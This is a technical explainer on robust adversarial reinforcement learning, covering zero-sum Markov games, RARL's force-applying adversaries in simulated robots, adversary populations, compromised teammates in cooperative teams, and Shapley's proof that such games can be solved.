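# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, and what carries over when the adversary is a teammate

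## Markov games, cooperative teams and worst-case adversaries

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning adds a second learner, the adversary, which earns reward only when the first, the protagonist, does badly. Training against the adversary is meant to help the protagonist cope with conditions its designers did not foresee, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. Researchers developed the method for single robots in simulation and have since applied the idea to cooperative teams, where the threat is a member that malfunctions or falls under an attacker's control while the others continue the shared task.

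Both versions rest on a small set of concepts from game theory and control engineering.

### A single decision-maker

The basic model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor of three cells as a running example. The agent steps left or right, each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, and entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the task.

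A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may choose at random. The simplest kind is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action whenever the agent is in the same state, such as "always step right" in the corridor. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a practical reason to prefer this kind. A random policy for choosing medical treatments is hard to explain to practitioners because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. Using only stationary deterministic policies doesn't reduce the best achievable performance when there is no adversary, because every Markov decision process of this sort has an optimal policy of that kind, but it can reduce it greatly when there is one.

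The discounted return is the sum of rewards with shrinking weights, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81. The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state. Under "always step right", the value V of the corridor's middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 0.976. The left-hand cell is one step further away and has a value of 0.857.

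### Two players with opposite aims

In a Markov game, several agents act in the same environment, and the next state depends on all their actions. A zero-sum Markov game has two players and a single reward function, which the protagonist tries to maximise and the adversary tries to minimise, so one side gains what the other loses. If the adversary has only one action, the game is a Markov decision process. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used as an example a soccer game on a four-by-five grid, in which both players choose their moves at the same time.

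The return of a policy now depends on the opponent, so a fair score needs a convention. The security value of a policy is the return that it guarantees against the worst adversary allowed. Writing R(π, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when it plays π and the adversary plays ν, the security value of π is

$$\min_{\nu} R(\pi,\nu).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, "always rock" has a security value of −1. Choosing each move with equal probability has a security value of 0, the highest possible.

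A policy's score against one particular opponent is little guide to its worst-case score. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two players alternate between two small payoff matrices, with γ = 0.9. The first player follows a fixed random policy and earns 6.71 against a certain fixed opponent. The most that any policy can guarantee in this game is 4.74, and an opponent that plays its best reply holds the first player's policy to −1.26. Littman found the same gap by experiment. He trained two soccer policies with ordinary Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and they won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent. When he froze them and trained a fresh challenger against each, they won no games, because Q-learning produces only predictable attacks and every predictable attack in that soccer game has a perfect defence. Two policies from his own method, which plans for the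 worst reply, won 35.0% and 37.5% against their challengers. A perfect policy would guarantee an even split, so training had not finished, but these policies still did far better than the Q-learning ones.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium policies are also the ones with the best security value, because such games have a well-defined value. With more than two players, or with rewards that are not zero-sum, an equilibrium policy may not have the best security value.

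### Uncertain models and rectangularity

An adversary can also represent uncertainty about the environment. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie somewhere in a set, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. For example, if a robot will work on floors of unknown friction, each level of friction gives a different model, and the policy has to do well on the worst one. Rewards may be uncertain too, though most of the theory concerns transitions.

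How hard this is depends on the shape of the set. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, recall that finding the worst model in an arbitrary set is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, which in practice rules out an efficient general method. Most work therefore assumes one of two forms of rectangularity, the property that the worst model can vary independently from one part of the problem to another.

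Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary picks the worst probabilities separately for each state-action pair. Suppose a good outcome is worth 10, action A reaches it with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and action B reaches it with probability 0.7. At the midpoint of its range, A is worth 7.5, which is more than B's 7. But the adversary picks 0.6, so A's worst-case value is 6 and B is the better choice.

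Under s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but within a state its choice for one action may limit its choices for others. Suppose an adversary sets the free parameter p in a three-state example from Grand-Clément. From the start, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise; the other action has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If an agent always picks the same action, the adversary can set p so that this action always leads to the bad state, and the agent's return is zero. An agent that tosses a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, which guarantees a return of about 2.37 with γ = 0.9. If the adversary could choose p separately for each action, as (s,a)-rectangularity allows, it could make both actions lead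 to the bad state, and the coin toss would guarantee only zero.

Both forms are zero-sum games, and Garrido-Merchán interprets the difference between them as who moves first. In the (s,a) case, the adversary sees the action before choosing the model, so the protagonist gains nothing by being unpredictable and a deterministic policy is enough. In the s case, the protagonist may need to randomise because the adversary commits before seeing the action. For a learned adversary, the difference is whether its network receives the protagonist's action as an input. Rectangularity also matters for computation. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result that these two forms are essentially the only ones that allow a general solution state by state, unless the rewards have special structure.

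### Teams, and members who turn hostile

In a cooperative team, all members receive the same reward, and the environment responds to their joint action, which is the combination of their individual actions. Under full observation, every member sees the whole state. For example, two warehouse robots might both receive a complete map of the floor. Under partial observation, each member sees only part of the state, such as the view from its own camera, and must act on its own history of observations. The standard model for the partial case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

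Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right with probability 0.8, then chooses a door without consulting the other. They score 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. The best plan depends on the penalty for choosing different doors. If the penalty is 2, each rescuer should follow their own signal, which averages 5.36, compared with 6.0 for a planner who sees both signals. If the penalty is 20, following the same signals averages −0.4, so the pair do better to ignore them and agree beforehand on a fixed door, which averages 0.

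Even with a shared reward and full observation, some equilibria can be poor. In another of his examples, two agents each choose among three options. Each agent receives 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third, while any mismatch gives 0 or −20. Both choosing the third option is a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by switching alone.

A compromised teammate is a member whose actions an adversary chooses while the others still pursue the shared reward. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each member receives a hidden label, honest or hostile, that stays fixed for the episode. ("Byzantine" describes a component that may fail in any way, including maliciously.) Every member chooses an action at each step, but the adversary's choice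 replaces a hostile member's. The environment's response and the shared reward depend on the actions actually executed. In the paper's main setting, at most one member is hostile. The defenders may use all available information during training, including the true state. In deployment they have only their own observations and are not told who is hostile.

In the rescuer example, suppose the rescuers score −2 when they split up, and an attacker who sees one rescuer's signal sends that rescuer to the opposite door. If the other rescuer follows its own signal, the average score falls from 5.36 to −1.36.

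### From control engineering to hostile teammates

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning grew out of control engineering. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025), in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, trace worst-case controller design back to the 1960s, then to George Zames, who formulated what became H-infinity control, and to Tamer Başar, who treated the problem as a zero-sum game between the controller and the disturbance. H-infinity control limits the largest factor by which a disturbance can grow into error, and Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe the goal as acceptable performance for a whole family of systems instead of a single one. Littman brought Markov games into machine learning in 1994 and warned that his two-player zero-sum case leaves out cooperation. Morimoto and Doya combined the two approaches in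 *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper that grew into a 2005 journal article, by training an "actor" against a "disturber". Their controller learned to swing up a simulated pendulum of 1 kg and could then also swing up one of 3 kg with thirty times the friction, where a standard controller failed, but the standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to deep neural networks and simulated walking robots, arguing that errors in a simulator act like extra forces on the robot. Single-agent work continues with, for example, *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which applies the same two-player game to quadrotor drones. Robust methods for teams date from 2019, when, according to Li and colleagues, M3DDPG prepared agents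 for small worst-case changes to one another's actions. Work by Phan and others in 2020 and 2021 extended this by treating every teammate as a possible adversary.

### What changes when the adversary joins the team

In the walking-robot experiments, the adversary pushes on the robot from outside. Making the adversary a teammate changes four things. A single-agent theorem or experimental lesson carries over only if it does not rely on something that one of these changes removes.

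1. The defenders are several and choose separately. A single protagonist can randomise over its whole action at once. Team members with no shared source of randomness must each toss their own coin, and two separate coins cannot make two robots always turn the same way and still keep an attacker guessing.

2. The executed action mixes honest and hostile parts. In the game that Pinto and colleagues set up, the protagonist's commands reach its motors intact and the adversary's forces arrive through a channel of their own. In a team the environment receives one joint action, with some components from honest members and some from the attacker, and the effect of the honest part depends on what fills the rest. It also matters how much the attacker knows. An insider sees the team's planned action before replacing its part, while a blind attacker does not.

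3. The hostile member may be unknown. A lone protagonist knows which actions are its own and which come from its opponent. A team of five with at most one compromised member has six possible line-ups to reckon with. Under partial observation, odd behaviour by a colleague may be sabotage, or it may be a sensible response to something that only the colleague can see.

4. The adversary controls a member whose work the task needs. Pinto and colleagues can set the strength of their adversary by limiting its force, and at zero force ordinary training returns. A compromised teammate does harm merely by withholding its own contribution. In the rescue problem the score of 10 takes two rescuers at the right door. Even a rescuer who knows for certain that its partner is hostile cannot guarantee more than −1.36, because against the attacker who reverses the signal every alternative to following its own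 signal scores −4 or worse.

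## How a learned adversary applies disturbance forces during training

Robots can learn cheaply in simulation, but no simulator exactly matches the friction, masses and motors of the real machine, so a policy tuned to the simulator may fail on the real robot. One remedy is to list every quantity the simulator might have wrong and train on many variations of them. Pinto and colleagues considered a complete list infeasible. Their method (RARL) instead trains an adversary to apply forces to the simulated robot as it learns.

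### Modelling errors as extra forces

If a simulator has the wrong friction, it predicts the wrong motion, but adding some force at the point of contact would correct the prediction. For instance, a floor with more friction than expected acts like an extra force on the robot's feet against the direction of travel.

An adversary's force can also imitate extra mass. Suppose a motor pushes a block with a force of 10 newtons. A block of 1 kg accelerates at 10 metres per second squared and a block of 2 kg at 5. To the controller, the heavier block behaves just like the lighter one with an adversary pushing back at 5 newtons. If the adversary can push with only 2 newtons, the heaviest block it can imitate is 1.25 kg.

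RARL's hypothesis is that a robot that copes with all disturbances will also cope with differences between training and use. The block example shows that this requires the adversary to have enough force to imitate the error and to push where the error would act.

Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary to find harmful disturbances, though random pushes would have been simpler. The space of possible disturbances can be larger than the robot's own action space, so random sampling would seldom find the harmful ones. The adversary also has to keep learning, because a protagonist trained against a fixed adversary could memorise its pattern of forces.

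### The objective and the force cap

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return in one fixed simulator. A first step towards robustness is to maximise the average return over many simulators, but a policy with a good average can still fail in some of them. Suppose policy A earns 100 on nine kinds of floor and 10 on the tenth, while policy B earns 80 on all ten. A has the better average, 91 against 80, but fails badly on one kind of floor.

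Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a measure that looks only at the bad cases. If ρ is the return in a randomly drawn simulator and $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the level below which a fraction α of the returns fall, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right].$$

With α at one tenth, A scores 10 and B scores 80. EPOpt, an earlier method, optimises this quantity directly by sampling many simulators with different masses and frictions and training on the worst of them. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) presents RARL as the same idea with a learned adversary replacing the collection of simulators.

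RARL's own objective is a zero-sum game over an episode of T steps. At each step both players see the state, the protagonist chooses an action $a^1$ with its policy π, and the adversary chooses a force $a^2$ with its policy ν:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right].$$

The goal of training is the policy with the highest security value, meaning the highest expected return it can guarantee against any allowed adversary. Pinto and colleagues argue that an adversary that minimises the return steers training towards the worst trajectories, and that a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile. The limit on the adversary's force therefore replaces the percentile α.

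The cap on the adversary's force corresponds only loosely to a CVaR percentile. "Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" gives no formula for converting newtons into percentiles, and CVaR, unlike a force cap, needs a probability for each simulator. In practice the cap is a setting to tune. Very large forces bias the training data and make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can prevent the robot from doing the task at all, leaving it nothing to learn.

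### The training loop

Solving the game exactly would mean computing an equilibrium at every update, which is far too expensive for continuous forces and joint angles. RARL alternates between the players instead:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both players acting, and use the protagonist's actions and rewards to improve the protagonist. Repeat for a set number of updates.
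3. Freeze the protagonist. Run fresh episodes, and use the adversary's actions and the negated rewards to improve the adversary, again for a set number of updates.
4. Return to step 2.

Freezing one player while the other learns makes this practical. When the adversary is frozen, its pushes are part of the environment, so the protagonist faces an ordinary Markov decision process and any single-agent algorithm can train it. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move a policy. Each player had a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

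The published algorithm lets the user choose how many updates to run in steps 2 and 3. The whole cycle ran 100 times for the easiest task and 500 times for the others. The procedure does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result that it can be unstable even for simple linear systems.

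### Where the adversary pushes

The experiments used five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. All the robots except the pendulum have to move forward.

| Simulated robot | What the protagonist controls | Where the adversary pushes | Force components |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | One force on the cart | Centre of the pendulum | 2 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Six joints | Torso and both feet | 6 |
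| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Two joints | Centre of the swimmer | 3 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Three joints | Foot | 2 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | Six joints | Both feet | 4 |

Pinto and colleagues hand-picked the points where the adversary applies force. They preferred to target known weak points and give the adversary powers that the protagonist lacks, rather than give both the same controls. They compared sharing the same controls to a learner and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car.

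The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When the cart stood still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down. On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally to hold the robot back while its foot was in the air. Once the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity and reduced friction.

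### What the 2017 experiments found

The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with each method from different random seeds, because results in this field vary widely between runs. They then tested the policies with no disturbance, against a newly trained adversary, and with changed mass and friction.

For the undisturbed test, they reported the return of the best policy that each method produced:

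| Task | TRPO baseline | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

Pinto and colleagues go further, writing that RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary and learns a better policy on all four of the harder tasks. Their claim rests on learning curves averaged over the 50 runs, while the table compares single best policies, so the claim and the table can both be right. On Hopper, returns varied much less from run to run with RARL, so fewer poor runs could have raised the average even though the best run was no better. That consistency benefits someone who trains a single policy. For someone who trains 50 and keeps the best one, RARL helps on HalfCheetah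 and Walker2d but not on Swimmer or Hopper.

For the second test, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. This estimates the policy's security value, but the estimate may be too high because the new adversary may miss the worst possible attack. RARL did better here, as expected, since its policies had trained against the same kind of adversary.

The test with changed mass and friction is stronger evidence, since both methods had trained only with the standard values. Pinto and colleagues varied the pendulum's mass, and varied both torso mass and friction for the three running and walking robots. They left Swimmer out because neither change affects it much. When friction differed from training, the baseline's return fell sharply and RARL's fell less. When they changed mass and friction together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher than the baseline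 for most combinations. This supports the idea that training against forces prepares a policy for errors in the model, although both the errors and the robots were simulated.

### One adversary or several

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) reported that training against a single adversary does not reliably produce robustness. In the paper's opening example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall.

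The usual kind of randomness doesn't solve this. Continuous-control policies normally draw each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. If the curve is narrow, the robot can still cancel the preferred wind, and if it is wide, gusts from the two sides average out within a few steps. The robot should prepare for a strong wind that blows in one direction for the whole episode, with the direction unknown in advance. A single adversary of this type can't represent that because, as in matching pennies, the good strategy mixes two plans and the adversary can learn only one.

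The proposed remedy is to train against a population of adversaries, each starting with different random parameters. The algorithm picks one at random for each episode and updates each adversary using only the episodes in which it played. If the robot becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can gain reward by disturbing it in a different way. No reward term forces the adversaries to differ, so their differences come from their random starting parameters and the noise in training.

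Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant (a four-legged robot), with ten seeds per setting. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO. Unlike RARL's adversary, theirs added its own action to the protagonist's motor commands, up to a quarter of the protagonist's maximum. They clipped the two actions separately so that the protagonist could not cancel the attack by running its motors at the limit.

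They chose the training settings by performance on a validation set that varied the mass of the torso and the friction of the whole scene. The final test used eight new combinations, with high friction on some parts and low friction on the rest. For comparison they also trained policies with domain randomisation, which draws new values of mass and friction for every episode. These policies trained on the very ranges that made up the validation set, a considerable advantage. The average returns were as follows:

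| Task and test set | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, final test | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, final test | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
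| Ant, final test | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

On the validation sets, a single adversary made almost no difference to HalfCheetah and Ant, and it lowered Hopper's return by 7.4%. On the final tests it helped, nearly doubling Hopper's return. A fair reading is that a single adversary can fail to help but is not useless.

The evidence for training with a population of adversaries is strong on Hopper and moderate on HalfCheetah, but there is hardly any on Ant, where five adversaries did no better than one in the final test. On Hopper, the benefit also varied with friction, which the average doesn't show. On five of the eight friction combinations, three adversaries raised the return from about 420 to about 2,200. On the other three combinations, every adversarially trained policy stayed near 600 or below, and the policies trained with one adversary scored slightly less than those trained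 with none. Policies trained with domain randomisation scored about 1,600 to 1,700 on all eight.

Hopper's test return rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then tended to decline. With the total amount of training fixed, adding adversaries leaves fewer episodes for each one. This may explain the decline, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish that.

They also swapped adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against one adversary earned high returns against their own opponent but very low ones against opponents from other seeds, while policies trained against three did well against all of them. As in Littman's soccer game, a high return against one opponent was a poor predictor of the worst case. The three adversaries might also have been weaker individually, which would make the swaps easier to handle, but the better results with changed friction suggest that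 this isn't the whole explanation.

Domain randomisation failed on HalfCheetah even though its training included the validation conditions. The policy did well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. The choice of range also mattered in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), where broad ranges did not consistently beat narrow ones, even when the test conditions lay inside the broad range and outside the narrow one. With an adversary, the designer doesn't have to choose a range but must still decide where the forces act and how strong they can be.

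Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the single adversary did so much better in 2017 because its force points were picked by hand. This is plausible, since a push on the foot can imitate a change in friction directly, whereas an adversary that acts through the motors is limited to disturbances the motors could produce. Pinto and colleagues had also argued against giving the adversary the protagonist's controls. But neither study tested the conjecture, and the two also differ in learning algorithm, number of seeds, adversary strength and test conditions.

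It is also unclear why populations of adversaries help. They may approximate the mixed strategy needed in the wind example, or they may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. To help decide between these explanations, Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving a single adversary a random input, so that it can commit to north or south at the start of an episode, and seeing whether the population's advantage disappears.

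### RARL as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Both sets of results are several years old. Newer studies mostly adapt RARL or use it as a baseline, and they run it with newer learning algorithms, so their scores don't measure the original program's performance.

The most direct recent test of the learned adversary comes from flight control. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, trained a controller to keep a small simulated aircraft on a looping path in wind. Their adversary changed six aerodynamic coefficients instead of applying forces directly, within limits on size and speed of change taken from flight data. The comparison group trained with random changes under the same limits. This isolates the benefit of learning which changes to make, which a comparison with undisturbed training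 cannot do.

After 500 training iterations, the RARL controllers strayed from the path by 4.21 metres on average, and the controllers trained with random changes by 4.94 metres. The largest error in each flight averaged 6.46 metres for the RARL controllers and 8.81 metres for the others. For these tests, Marquis and colleagues used an adversary that they had trained against a separate conventional controller, so neither group had faced it in training. They trained only four controllers per group, but the worst RARL controller still had a smaller mean error than the best of the others.

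After only 100 iterations, the order was reversed, with RARL the worst method at 5.83 metres against 4.76 for random changes. Marquis and colleagues suggest that the controller had not yet converged while also facing an opponent that kept learning. So the advantage of a learned adversary depends on a long enough training run.

According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary can converge faster than the protagonist, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Wu and colleagues found that a simulated walker visited many states during training in which it had a low torso, poor posture and almost no forward speed. A robot learns little about walking from such states. Like several other remedies, theirs changes the adversary's reward, in this case to discourage attacks on a robot that is already close to falling.

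An earlier paper from the same team has the most detailed scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, ran RARL on top of soft actor-critic (SAC), a more recent learning algorithm, with five seeds per task. They then froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, as in the 2017 experiments. Besides their own method, UACER, they included three earlier attempts to improve on RARL:

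| Method | Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 | 233 | 15 | 227 |
| CAT | 0 | 229 | 10 | 193 |
| QARL | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
| UACER | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |

UACER, which combines several value estimates to stabilize learning, scored highest on every task. RARL came second or third each time and performed about as well as methods designed to replace it. The differences among the four older methods are mostly small compared with the spread between seeds. On the cartpole task, for example, RARL scored 107, with an error of 183.

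In Wu and colleagues' measurements, the adversary did not make training consistently less stable, although they describe instability as a basic fault of adversarial training. They measured the average drop in performance from one evaluation to the next. Compared with SAC without an adversary, RARL had smaller drops on two tasks (56% against 61%, and 30% against 33%) and larger drops on the other two (3.9% against 3.4%, and 6.9% against 4.5%).

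The 2026 paper by the same team repeats the exact RARL scores for Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, so it doesn't confirm them independently. It also compares RARL with plain SAC, listing 261 for SAC and 258 for RARL on Walker-Run, for example, but no adversary attacked the SAC policies. Neither paper shows how much better RARL withstands a new adversary than ordinary training does, which was the original question.

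*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a broader comparison, tested 20 learning methods under 220 changed conditions, such as altered gravity, body shape and motor strength. The methods that disturb the simulator during training, RARL and domain randomisation, scored 6.6 points higher than their underlying algorithms, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. That figure pools both methods, so RARL's share of the gain is unclear. In a separate test on Hopper, a version of domain randomisation had the best results under changed dynamics, the type of change RARL is meant for. But that version ran on SAC, while RARL ran on PPO and TRPO. SAC-type methods were generally stronger on the walking and running tasks, so the ranking partly reflects the underlying algorithm.

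Chen and colleagues' settings also show how much adjustment RARL needs. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they kept the original push points, capped each adversary's force at 5 newtons and alternated the two players' updates one for one. For a maze and a car-racing task, they weakened the adversary's part in training. The protagonist received two to five blocks of updates for each block the adversary received. The adversary joined only after a warm-up of 40,000 to 300,000 steps, and it applied no force with a probability of 0.25 to 0.5.

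## Why two-player zero-sum Markov games can be solved

The game behind RARL has a solution, although RARL's training loop is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. A simple procedure finds the solution when the states are few enough to list and the rules are known. This result goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which defined these games. A retrospective by Solan and Vieille (2015), also titled *Stochastic games*, describes them as the first general model of a game that unfolds over time.

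### Shapley's operator

Suppose that only one step of the game remains. In state s, the protagonist and the adversary simultaneously choose actions a and b, and the protagonist receives the reward r(s, a, b). These rewards form a matrix with a row for each of the protagonist's actions and a column for each of the adversary's. The value of the matrix is the highest average reward that the protagonist can guarantee by choosing rows at random. In a version of matching pennies where the protagonist's reward is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the protagonist guarantees an average of 0.5 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, and no other probabilities guarantee as much.

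With two steps left, each pair of actions yields an immediate reward and determines the probability of each next state. The players already know the value of each state with one step left, so they can add the discounted expected value of the next state to each entry of the reward matrix. The value of the resulting matrix game is the value of the two-step game. The three-step game can be solved from the two-step game in the same way, and *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) uses this recursion to prove the general result.

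Shapley's operator T is the rule that performs one such step. It takes a list V of values, one for each state, and returns a new list:

$$(TV)(s)=\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here p and q are the two players' action probabilities in state s, and P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the next state is s′. If the adversary has only one action, the minimum disappears and T is the usual update for a Markov decision process.

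In a game that never ends, adding one more step doesn't change a state's value, so the true values V* satisfy TV* = V*. Value iteration finds them by starting from any guess and applying T repeatedly.

Matching pennies repeated forever has a single state. With γ = 0.9, its value satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.9V, so V = 5. Starting from 0, value iteration produces 0.5, then 0.95, then 1.355. The error starts at 5 and shrinks by a tenth with each update, to 4.5, 4.05 and then 3.645. After 59 updates it is below 0.01.

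The same calculation gives the figure of 4.74 for Garrido-Merchán's game, which alternates between two matrices with values 0 and 1. The values of the two states satisfy V₀ = 0.9V₁ and V₁ = 1 + 0.9V₀, so V₀ ≈ 4.74 and V₁ ≈ 5.26.

### Why every update reduces the error

If two guesses, V and W, differ by at most d in every state, the matrices built from them contain the same rewards and differ only in the discounted average of the next state's value. So no entry differs by more than γd.

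Next, compare any two matrices whose entries differ by at most c. The protagonist can take the probabilities that are best for the first matrix and use them on the second. Against every column, its average reward is at most c lower than before, so the second matrix's value is at most c below the first's. The same argument with the matrices exchanged shows that it is at most c above. Putting c = γd gives

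$$\max_s\,|(TV)(s)-(TW)(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s\,|V(s)-W(s)|.$$

A rule that brings any two guesses closer by a fixed factor is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach that point from any starting guess. By the inequality with W = V*, each update cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

In matching pennies the error shrinks by a factor of exactly γ, because the players' actions don't affect the future. Renault gives an example in which they do. It resembles a standoff in which the protagonist wants to cross a yard and the adversary has one snowball. At each step the protagonist waits or runs, and the adversary holds or throws. If the protagonist waits and the adversary holds, the protagonist earns 0 and they face the same choice again. If the protagonist runs and the adversary throws, the protagonist earns 0 forever. If the protagonist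 runs while the adversary holds, or waits while the adversary throws, it earns 1 at every step from that step on, which is worth 10 in total with γ = 0.9.

Those endings have known values, so only the standoff needs iteration:

| Updates | Matching pennies: estimate | Error | Standoff: estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 4.05 | 6.45 | 1.15 |
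| 3 | 1.355 | 3.645 | 7.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.720 | 3.281 | 7.32 | 0.28 |

The standoff converges faster because it often ends at once, so an error in the estimated value of continuing matters less. The protagonist should wait half the time if the game lasts one step, but with probability 0.76 if the game has no step limit, because a fruitless wait then only causes a delay.

This proof depends on the discount. According to Hoffman and Karp's 1966 paper *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Shapley had originally assumed that play ends with probability 1. The two assumptions are closely related because a game that stops with probability 0.1 after every step has the same expected total reward as an endless game with γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the guarantee weakens and the number of updates grows. Farina (2024) noted in *Markov (aka stochastic) games* that approximate solutions are tractable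 when γ is bounded away from 1, but listed efficient computation in general as an open problem, even for two-player zero-sum games.

RARL's objective is undiscounted and has a fixed number of steps, so applying the operator once per step, from the last step backwards, solves the game exactly. But the best policy may then depend on how many steps remain. In an undiscounted standoff, for example, the protagonist should wait with probability 0.57 when two steps remain and 0.5 when one remains.

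### Why max-min equals min-max

The operator lets the protagonist maximise first and the adversary minimise second, but this order doesn't disadvantage the protagonist if it can randomise. In matching pennies, the protagonist would certainly lose if it had to announce "heads", but announcing "I will toss a fair coin" does it no harm because the adversary can't predict the toss. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite matrix game where both players may randomise, the highest expected payoff that one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit it.

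This equality holds for a Markov game because it holds for the matrix in each state. Suppose that in every state the protagonist uses the probabilities that are best for the matrix built from V*. Then from any state s, whatever the adversary does, the expected reward now plus the expected discounted V* of the next state is at least V*(s). Applying this bound at each step shows that after n steps, the expected discounted reward so far plus γⁿ times the expected V* of the current state is still at least V*(s). The last term goes to zero as n grows, so the protagonist's expected total discounted reward is at least V*(s).

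The adversary can make the mirror-image argument to hold the protagonist to V*(s). In the notation R(π, ν) for the protagonist's expected return, therefore,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}R(\pi,\nu)=\min_{\nu}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,\nu)=V^*(s).$$

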